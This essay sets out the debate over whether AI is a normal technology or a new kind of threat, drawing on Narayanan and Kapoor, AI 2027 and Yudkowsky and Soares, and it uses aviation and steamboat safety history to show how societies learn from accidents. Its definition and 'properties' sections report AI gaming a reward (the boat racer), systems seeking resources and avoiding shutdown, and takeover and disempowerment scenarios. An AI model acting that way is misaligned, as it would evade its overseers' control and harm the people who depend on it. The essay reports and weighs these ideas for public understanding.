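# Are the risks of AI ordinary technological disruption or a new kind of threat?

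## What the two descriptions claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people use their minds, such as translating a text, writing a program or recognising a face. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have started using such systems, and governments have begun to write rules for them. Almost everyone who studies AI agrees that it can do harm, but they disagree about what sort of harm to expect.

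The normal-technology view is that societies should understand and govern AI as they did electricity and the internet, however large its effects. The new-threat view is that advanced AI brings dangers different in kind from those of earlier technologies, and that ordinary regulation will not contain them. The journalist Derek Thompson traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy to this one disagreement in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

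### The basic terms

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that changes how they organise it. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around it, which took decades.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were all frontier models in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says in *Converging Risks* (2026) that it is hard to decide which models count as frontier models, because a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks no harder to a person.

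An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Besides listing flights to Paris, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the airline's website, choose a flight and pay for it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines misalignment as an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. One example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It was rewarded for points and could score indefinitely by circling one area and hitting the same targets, so it did that instead of heading for the finish line. The program did what its reward specified, but the designers had specified the wrong thing. Misalignment therefore differs from misuse, in which someone intends harm, and from an accident, in which something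 breaks.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including science and planning. Chess programs already have that kind of lead, but only at chess. No superintelligence exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea is incoherent as people usually conceive it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes control of the world's resources, including those people need to survive, because it can make more paperclips with more resources.

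Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe of that sort a speculative risk, meaning that it is not yet known whether the true risk is zero. The term does not imply that the risk is small. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true figure was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements resolved the doubt. An estimate of 10% for nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how history might unfold, which measurement cannot resolve. They think catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid, because the real risk may be zero and research could show whether it is.

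### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make three claims when they call AI normal technology. The first is a description of present-day AI as a tool, which they say is neither accurately nor usefully pictured as a humanlike mind when trying to understand its effects. The second is a prediction that, for the foreseeable future, the great economic and social changes will take decades, with people and organisations in control throughout. A reader can doubt this prediction and still accept the description of 2025's chatbots. The third is a prescription that people can and should keep control of AI, which they argue requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

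The prediction is based on the idea that AI affects the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text. Companies turn the method into products, and people and firms decide whether to use them. Finally, whole industries change their structure, habits and rules around the products, a process economists call diffusion. Each stage can move only so fast, so a jump in what models can do does not bring an equal jump in their effects.

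Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the danger in two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power over the world, and humans then lose control of that power. In their account, people who believe in superintelligence have no hope of blocking the first step, so they work on alignment, the effort to make even very powerful systems act in people's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor trust alignment much less and would block the first step with audits, monitoring, limits on access and mechanisms that stop a system when it misbehaves.

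The essay's scope is narrower than its title. It presents its picture of the future as the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. It does not try to predict what comes after, comparing this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. It also leaves out military AI.

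In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that a normal technology can have large, unpredictable and harmful effects. Many readers of their original essay, published five months earlier, had taken "normal" to mean "minor", although its second sentence compares AI to electricity. Cars and social media changed societies in ways that nobody could have predicted from the technology itself, and chatbots have begun to do the same. People's attachment to AI companions, and the mental disturbance that flattering chatbots can feed, surprised most observers, whereas the manipulation of elections by AI, which many had thought imminent, had not materialised. The original essay also lists many harms to expect, including entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and heavy job losses in particular occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal,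 these harms matter far more than the catastrophes.

In the guide, which they published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also summarize their thesis. They argue that a long causal chain lies between an increase in AI capability and its effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so people have many points at which they can shape the result. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to anyone who shares it. When some readers warmed to the thesis after GPT-5 disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected them, because the thesis never depended on weak models. New releases therefore do little to undermine the thesis, but this also makes it hard to test against anything an AI company announces. The speed at which people adopt AI for consequential work would be a better test. Narayanan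 and Kapoor say they would be more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurred, with AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better.

The label "normal" remains awkward. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels rather abnormal. Narayanan replied that AI is a technology to take seriously, and he counted even existential threats among the "valid things to worry about". He disagrees with others about the timetable and thinks they leave out many bottlenecks.

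### AI as a new kind of threat

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published less than two weeks before the Princeton essay, predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It is a scenario, a detailed story of how events might unfold, that draws on trend extrapolation, wargames and comments from experts. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the 2027 date plausible, though most of them expect a later one.

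The AI Futures Project gave its reasons more directly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It thinks that some time in the next two to ten years, AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement and become so capable that today's calculations of what it cannot do will no longer matter. The reply calls this its biggest disagreement with the normal-technology view, and others follow from it. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough, and it sees no good reason to give "speculative" risks a lower priority. It is also most concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and the military, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. Their case for slow adoption does not cover the military.

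Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) go further in their book *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of disaster from AI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They argue that companies are enlarging systems they do not understand and will not be able to restrain, and that these companies may reach superintelligence within years or decades.

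The book and the scenario make different claims, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the other. *AI 2027* is mainly about how fast AI will advance. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what happens once superhuman AI arrives, whenever that is, so a reader who finds the scenario's dates absurd has not yet answered their argument. Someone who thinks researchers will solve alignment in time can accept the dates and still reject the book. A critical review in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, finds the extinction thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The book's title is true only if the answers to all three are bad for humanity. The new-threat view in general requires much less, since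 many of its adherents hold that even a low chance of extinction would justify making the problem a priority.

### The properties that would set AI apart

What do electricity and the internet lack that AI has, or soon might have? Writers on the new-threat side name five things.

AI systems can pursue goals. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises the argument, a system with almost any sufficiently ambitious objective has reasons to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and gain influence over whatever decides its success. It could do this without malice, given an objective and enough ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an agent built like the boat racer would be more useless than dangerous in the real world, and that organisations give important work only to systems that have already proved reliable in less important work.

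The AI Futures Project calls AI abnormal mainly because it is general. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as he would consult a paralegal, with no special installation and often without his employer's knowledge. But electricity is a general-purpose technology too, so generality alone does not set AI apart. AI is new in that it resembles a human assistant, which makes it easy to use in existing work.

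AI developers do not foresee all their models' abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, and their online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrast it with traditional software, which programmers write by hand. Engineers set up a procedure, gradient descent, that gradually adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors, and then they test the result. Thompson likewise singles out emergent risks that a model's own developers did not know about.

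AI may come to improve itself, whereas cars, as Thompson remarks, changed the world without turning themselves into fighter jets. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems themselves, such as the need for real-world data and the slowness of institutions, and that better technical design does not remove them.

Finally, humanity may be unable to recover from a failure. The engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology on this point. He adds that AI is worse in one respect, because bombs need rare materials, while a model spreads easily once its parameters are public.

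None of these properties is new on its own. Nuclear weapons can do irreversible damage, pathogens evolve without anyone's instruction, and simple game programs pursue goals. The new-threat case depends on the properties combining in one system that is capable at almost everything, pursues a goal of its own, and gets better at both. People who hold the normal-technology view can therefore accept much about each property, but they have to deny either that the combination will arise or that ordinary controls will fail to contain it.

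### Four questions in one dispute

Arguments about AI often mix up four separate questions: how large the harm could be, whether it is of a new kind, how fast it could come and what remedy it needs. The Industrial Revolution was enormous but slow. A computer virus can spread around the world in a day and still be a familiar kind of problem. The boat racer's behavior was odd in a newer way, but it harmed nobody. People who agree about a danger can also disagree about the remedy. Two officials may both fear that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but one may want to restrict the models while the other wants to screen purchases of biological materials.

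Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately about AI's economic effects and its safety. On economics, they argue that better models do not remove the barriers to diffusion. On safety, they argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, which they do not think particularly hard. They write in the guide that these arguments have little in common, so a person can coherently accept the economic one and reject the other. They therefore avoid the most common mistake, which is to conclude that alarm about AI's dangers must be overblown because AI has not upended the labour market. They also warn that attempts to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* tend to be inconsistent. That warning is fair to anyone who simply averages the two timetables, but it has little force against someone who agrees with one view about jobs and the other about risk.

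### Who answers what

Thompson agrees with the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor about jobs but not about risk. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that Thompson fears AI's use in cyberattacks and biology and thinks its emergent abilities justify exceptional government action. They reject his remedy but concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, which makes it coherent for him to treat jobs and risk differently.

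Makrehchi also combines the two descriptions, but divides them differently. He expects AI's typical effects to be governable and its extreme effects to be possibly unprecedented. He proposes five tests of which condition holds: whether simple trends still predict performance, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits reduce harm, whether computing power and energy still constrain growth, and whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years. The first test is the weakest, because AI Futures forecasts a smooth curve that grows very steep without any jump, so a trend that holds perfectly could still lead to the outcome AI Futures fears.

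The Federation of American Scientists divides the debate over AI into three camps, which it calls mirage, normal technology and autonomous power. It finds that they differ most in whom or what they regard as the actor. The mirage camp looks at investors, salesmen and credulous officials. The normal-technology camp looks at people and institutions working with AI. The autonomous-power camp regards the AI system itself as an actor. Each camp also reasons from its own precedents (cryptocurrencies for the first, steam and electricity for the second, biological evolution and pandemics for the third), and much of their disagreement over policy follows from which precedents they choose.

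Some critics reject the terms of the debate. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, regards both the panic over rogue machine minds and the utopian promises as broken metaphors that misdirect public concern and get in the way of good law. The education writer Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, also objects to the calmer label and treats the word "normal" as rhetoric. Others argue that warnings of extinction serve the industry that issues them.

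| Who | How large? | New in kind? | How fast? | What remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Serious and society-wide; extinction is speculative | No | Decades | Resilience and rules for each sector |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Beyond the Industrial Revolution | Yes, as AI nears the level of top humans | Years, once AI automates AI research | Solve alignment before AI becomes superhuman |
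| Yudkowsky and Soares | Human extinction | Yes | Years or decades to superintelligence | Change course before anyone builds it |
| Thompson | Severe in computer security and biology | No for jobs, yes for risk | Slow for jobs, quick for new dangers | Exceptional limits on what companies may release |
| Makrehchi | Manageable as a rule, extreme at worst | Partly | Faster than treaties can follow | Ordinary standards, plus a separate plan for extreme cases |
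| Federation of American Scientists: mirage | Fraud, waste, bias, systems that do not work | No | Progress may stall | Scepticism and careful purchasing |
| Federation of American Scientists: normal technology | Up to that of past industrial revolutions | No | Decades | Supervision and institutional reform |
| Federation of American Scientists: autonomous power | Up to extinction | Yes | Years | Control of frontier AI and computing power |
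| Sinha | Fear of rogue minds misdirects concern | No | – | Regulation free of mythical language |

### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, and in November they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk.

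The statement depends on how it defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has meant many things, so the group settled on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and act on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything, and does so faster and more cheaply. All five agree that before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology. When it takes over one task, the people who did it can probably move to another. When it automates one part of AI research, another part limits the pace, so progress speeds up without exploding. Companies hand over tasks gradually, as they come to trust the systems.

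Strong AGI within the next decade would differ from ordinary technological disruption because it would by definition learn new tasks at least as well as the workers it displaced, leaving them no obvious jobs to move into. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their view would have failed or ceased to be useful.

Much of the dispute is therefore over whether strong AGI will arrive by about 2035. Both sides accept that if it does, the comparison with electricity no longer holds. Both also expect steady employment and average growth before strong AGI arrives, so the evidence people usually cite, including Thompson's accurate figures, doesn't favor either view. Evidence about whether AI can take over AI research could help decide between them.

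Some of the agreement is true by definition, since a technology defined as doing everything people do could hardly be ordinary. The agreement is also imprecise about when AI would stop being normal. The *AI 2027* authors expect this to happen somewhat before AI meets the full definition. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might remain useful for most of the way to strong AGI if the route is gradual. One of their earlier essays, listed in *At a glance* as "AGI is not a milestone", denies that any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

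The two sides still disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a property of a system together with its surroundings. They argue that developers cannot produce it in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because it requires long feedback from the real world, which sets the pace. *AI 2027* treats today's systems as forerunners of strong AGI, expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research, and considers strong AGI more likely than not within ten years. The two sides also disagree about control. Both say that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. But *AI 2027* expects the other defences to fail as systems become superhuman, so it considers alignment indispensable, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it only helpful.

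In the joint statement, "normal" describes how AI works and spreads before strong AGI. It does not mean that AI is safe during that period. A criminal does not need strong AGI to break into a hospital's network with a frontier model, so Thompson's worries about computer security and biology fall within the period that both camps call normal.

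## How societies learn to control dangerous technologies

People learned from accidents how to make steam boilers, airliners and cars safe, and the normal-technology view depends on people doing the same with AI.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat learning to control dangerous technologies as a question of who bears the consequences of poor safety. A firm that skimps on safety keeps the savings, while its customers and workers suffer the accidents. Customers can rarely tell how safe a product is, so a careful firm spends more and gains little, and competition lowers safety across the industry.

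Societies learn to control dangerous technologies by responding to one accident after another. After an accident harms people, investigators find its cause, and lawmakers, regulators or courts make the producer bear the cost. They do this by setting standards and inspecting for compliance, awarding damages, or requiring labels and certificates so that buyers know what they are getting. Once accidents cost the producer more than precautions do, it takes the precautions and the harm falls. Narayanan and Kapoor name American garment factories, meatpacking plants, mines, steamboats and early aviation as industries that raced to cut safety, and they hold that such a race ends when firms have to pay for the results.

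### Aviation

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, measures the risk of flying by the number of passenger boardings per passenger death. The table gives his worldwide figures for commercial flights, from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
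| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of flying fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade, and by the last period flying was about 39 times safer than in the first. Making new safety rules after crashes would produce this decline, but better engines and cheaper electronics could have produced some of it without any regulator. Barnett said in MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* that he was measuring the trend, not explaining it. The histories of particular hazards are better evidence because we can trace them from the crash to the rule to the result.

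One such hazard is controlled flight into terrain, in which a competent crew flies a working plane into the ground or the sea without noticing the danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) recounts the American response. In the early 1970s, several studies found that a device warning pilots of nearby ground would have prevented many of these crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended the device, and the FAA required it on large airliners in 1974 and on smaller jets in 1978. The FAA left out turboprops because experts thought these propeller planes responded quickly enough for a pilot to escape. But turboprops kept flying into hillsides, and investigators found that the device would have saved many of them. In 1992 the FAA required it on turboprops with ten or more passenger seats.

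In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The plane carried the required warning device, but the device measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. By then, engineers had developed a version that compares the plane's position with a digital map. A government research centre studied the crashes from 1985 to 1995 and concluded that the new version could have prevented 95% to 100% of them. In 2000, the FAA required it on nearly all American turbine-powered planes with six or more passenger seats.

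The National Business Aviation Association asked the FAA to exempt private operators, who wanted to choose their own equipment. The FAA refused, partly because crashes of corporate jets had prompted two of the investigators' three recommendations. The association now credits the original device with a dramatic effect. Large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before the 1974 rule and two a year by the mid-1970s. The Flight Safety Foundation cites an Airbus analysis showing that the worldwide rate fell by a further factor of seven between 1997 and 2017. The foundation attributes much of that later fall to better cockpit displays, so the warning rules don't account for all of it.

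The crash of Delta Flight 191 at Dallas in 1985 shows how regulators can learn from an accident to improve an existing safeguard. The plane flew into a microburst, a narrow column of sinking air that spreads out when it hits the ground. A plane that enters one first meets a headwind and speeds up, so the pilots reduce power. Seconds later the wind is behind them, and the plane is too slow to stay up. The crash killed 137 people, including a driver on a nearby highway. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1011*, a history of the accident, airlines already had to teach pilots about such winds, but only in ground training, and the lessons may have encouraged crews to ride out a microburst instead of escaping it. The wind sensors around the airport were too slow to help. Afterwards the FAA required pilots to practise the escape in flight training. Doppler radar, which can detect these winds and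 was nearly ready in 1985, was installed at 45 high-risk American airports by 1997.

The aviation industry is still learning to prevent accidents. IATA, the airlines' international trade association, counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, about the same as the ten-year average of 1.31 (*Safety Report*, 2026). Fatal accidents have become rarer, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Yet governments completed only 63% of the investigation reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023. African states completed 19%, and African airlines have the highest accident rate in the world. However, the former Soviet states in IATA's tables completed the most reports (81%) and still had the second-highest accident rate in 2025, which suggests that finding a cause does little good unless somebody acts on it.

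### Steamboats, share prices and driverless cars

Boilers on American steamboats exploded regularly in the early nineteenth century. Congress passed an inspection law in 1838, but it was weak, and explosions kept killing passengers. As with the terrain warnings, it took more deaths to get a stronger rule. The law Congress passed in 1852 provided for federal inspectors, pressure tests and licensed engineers.

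In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss the same afternoon. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, though how large a part is disputed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves too far too fast. Circuit breakers work whatever started the fall, so regulators did not have to wait for a complete explanation or rely on anyone reacting within seconds during the next crash. Narayanan and Kapoor take the episode as a model for new areas in which AI could do serious damage.

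Part of the penalty for poor safety in self-driving cars came from the market. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo expanded cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. It fell behind Waymo and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Critics accuse Tesla of using its customers as test drivers, and it faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators.

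Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped self-driving car companies succeed. They may be right, especially about Cruise, but four companies are a small sample, and a company with better technology would both crash less and attract more passengers. Their argument about regulation is more persuasive. American officials imposed few detailed rules in advance. They set some standards, collected evidence and kept the power to revoke a licence, so a company could lose its business over one bad accident. Companies therefore could not let their cars learn by crashing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each improved version could do.

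### What the loop needs

After each of these accidents, society was still able to respond. Flight 191 killed 137 people, but the airlines, investigators and regulators remained intact. The investigators could also find the cause, because the plane's recorders had preserved its speed and its crew's conversation almost to the moment of impact. And there was somebody to hold responsible, since airlines have licences that can be revoked and money to pay damages.

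Learning from accidents also takes time. More than 25 years passed between the first American rule on terrain warnings and the rule of 2000. The delay was manageable because planes hit mountains in much the same way in 2000 as in 1974. If a technology changes a great deal while officials are studying the last accident, their rule may suit only a version that is no longer in use.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge some of these limits. They accept that a company might grow so large that punishing it after a disaster would do little to make up for the harm. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale, and they see this as a reason to prevent such concentration of power. They also accept that regulators could act too late if firms adopted AI very quickly, though as of April 2025 they had seen no quick adoption for consequential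 tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. But they think slow rule-making is a problem even at the present pace, which is one reason they want societies to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, before anyone knows exactly what the harm will be.

### Accidents that allow no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the accident that matters most will leave nobody able to respond. While AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, researchers can watch them fail, work out why and try again. Once a system is strong enough to overpower humanity, losing control of it would leave people dead or powerless, and so unable to learn from the failure. Researchers must therefore develop their methods on weak systems, and those methods must work the first time they are used on a strong one. They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe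 on the ground for as long as they like, but conditions in space are different, and they cannot bring it back for repairs.

In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) focus more on whether people can recover from a catastrophe than on how many it kills. They class the Black Death as a catastrophe people recovered from, although it killed a third of Europe. An existential catastrophe by definition leaves no chance to install better safeguards afterwards, so they conclude that only prevention will work.

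However, a definition cannot show that such an accident is likely. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask for separate evidence that something goes wrong, that the damage spreads, that people fail to stop it, and that the survivors cannot recover. Evidence that AI could cause a financial collapse, for example, does not show that it could cause extinction. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone.

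The normal-technology reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that smaller failures will come first. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might run red lights or steal the paperclips, and its owner would switch it off long before anyone put such a machine in charge of something important. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions may be warnings of this sort.

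Yudkowsky and Soares can grant that there will be warnings, but they doubt that a lesson from a weak system will still hold for a much stronger one. The history of aviation gives them some support. Experts wrongly applied lessons from jets to turboprops and corrected the mistake only after further crashes. The Cali plane carried a device designed to prevent this kind of accident, but it failed on a steep slope. If lessons transfer so imperfectly from one aircraft to another, one should not be confident that they will transfer from today's chatbots to a superintelligence. But the 1974 device did prevent many crashes despite its blind spot, and the normal-technology view does not depend on any single safeguard working perfectly. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI will become more powerful in steps small enough that lessons from one remain mostly useful at the next.

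If a share *p* of serious AI accidents is unrecoverable, and each accident is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* accidents is unrecoverable is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the risk is about 10% after ten accidents and passes one half at the 69th. When *p* is 10%, the risk is about 65% after ten accidents and passes one half at the seventh. A society that learns from accidents can do so quite safely for a while if unrecoverable ones are rare enough, but it can't go on indefinitely unless it also makes them rarer.

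Nobody has measured *p*. Humanity has never had an unrecoverable accident with any technology, but this is weak evidence about *p*, because people who had suffered such an accident would not be able to record it.

Both sides would also object to the assumption that the share stays constant. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it to fall as people repair what each accident reveals. If it starts at 10% and halves after every accident, the risk over ten accidents is about 19% instead of 65%. More than three-quarters of that remaining risk comes from the first two accidents, before people have had much chance to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the share to rise as systems grow stronger. If it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each time, the risk over ten accidents is about 43%. They actually fear that the share is close to zero while systems are weak and close to 100% once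 they are strong. In that case, a long run of harmless accidents would be almost no evidence that the next one will be harmless.

The assumption that accidents are independent is just as doubtful. Suppose, along the lines of Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example, that there is a 10% chance that all serious accidents are unrecoverable and a 90% chance that none are. Ten accidents would then carry the same 10% risk as one, and surviving the first would show that the rest are recoverable too. But links between accidents can also increase the risk. If thousands of firms build on the same few models, a single flaw can cause many failures at once, before anyone has learned from the first. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point using the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and Sienicki and Sienicki share the concern.

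### Harm that builds up without an accident

If social media harms its users, there is no wreckage to examine, as there is after a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the loop has worked badly for social media. The algorithms that choose what each user sees are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. They say the companies have arguably neglected safety. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendations, the market did not correct the problem, and regulators were slow.

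They offer two reasons for the contrast with transport. When a plane crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about what the products do to people. Transport has also had more than a century to develop standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility, so social media may be at a similarly early stage. The second reason is more comforting, but time will help regulators only if researchers eventually establish which products cause which harms.

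Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to start gathering evidence early. Current records are poor. The AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, according to Grey and Segerie, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its entries come from news reports. The news covers car crashes but usually misses gradual harms, such as a slow loss of trust in what people read. There may also be nobody to hold responsible for gradual harms because, as Grey and Segerie observe, they arise from many actors at once.

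The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that such harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes decisive risk, in which an uncontrollable AI takes over in an obvious way, from accumulative risk, in which lesser harms gradually weaken a society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Jedlička (2026) summarises her main scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?* before criticising it. In this scenario, AI assistants manipulate people, attacks on computer systems and biological threats multiply, surveillance erodes trust, economies become unstable and people lose rights. None of these would destroy civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with, and eventually civilisation collapses. The share of unrecoverable accidents in the earlier arithmetic then means little, because every accident might be recoverable if it came by itself.

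Narayanan and Kapoor recommend shifting focus from sudden takeover to gradual damage, a shift they say roughly follows hers. But much of the harm in her account comes from hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about ordinary businesses pursuing profit. They regard the accumulated harm as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

### Gradual disempowerment

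*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a process that requires neither attackers nor accidents. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs workers. If a ruler treats people badly enough, they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fire on a crowd. This gives even people who have never voted some power over those who govern them.

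As AI takes over people's work, institutions have less reason to serve them. A government that draws its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines has less to lose by neglecting its citizens. Firms hand their decisions to AI because competitors who do so gain an advantage. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch, so culture responds less to human needs. Changes in one area make the others worse, since companies that no longer depend on workers can still lobby the governments that write the rules. Every step may look sensible to the person who takes it, and every AI system may do exactly what its user asked. People may lose the means to change their institutions before they notice that those institutions no longer serve them.

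Oil states offer a rough precedent. Many political scientists think that rulers who live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens because they do not need to tax them. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy long before it found oil and remained one. Together, these cases suggest that the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe is real, but that the need for taxes is not the only thing that keeps governments accountable.

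Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise that institutions will stop needing people. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. If they are right, workers will keep their bargaining power through these new jobs. Their argument would not hold for strong AGI, which could do those jobs too.

Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different objection. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, because they may keep the right to overrule a system, the ability to replace it and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these safeguards would fail. A ministry that uses AI to process tax returns has given up very little control if it can switch to another system next year. It has given up much more if the officials who understood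 the work have retired and no other system can do it.

Jedlička argues that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that would slow the process down. In both, people lose their jobs, privacy and influence and hardly fight back. He thinks this is implausible, because people respond to what they believe is happening. In a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to displace them may organise against it well before it can. Others will organise to defend it, and countries with different governments will respond differently. A steady slide into powerlessness is therefore only one of several possible futures.

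This is a good objection to the claim that the slide would meet no resistance, but it offers little reassurance. Jedlička expects the approach of advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and he uses historical comparisons to illustrate possibilities, not to estimate how likely they are. Resistance also doesn't always succeed. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will need them less and less. If both are right, much depends on whether people resist while employers still need their labour.

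## How fast AI takes effect in the economy

How long employers will need human labour depends partly on how quickly AI spreads through ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this spread to take decades because each of the four stages between a new AI method and its economic effects has its own speed limit.

### The four stages

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes four stages: invention (a new method), innovation (a product built on it), adoption (the decision to use the product) and diffusion (the wider change in firms, habits and laws). Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay, which have the same title, give an example of each stage and a way to measure it.

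| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests of ability | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
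| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

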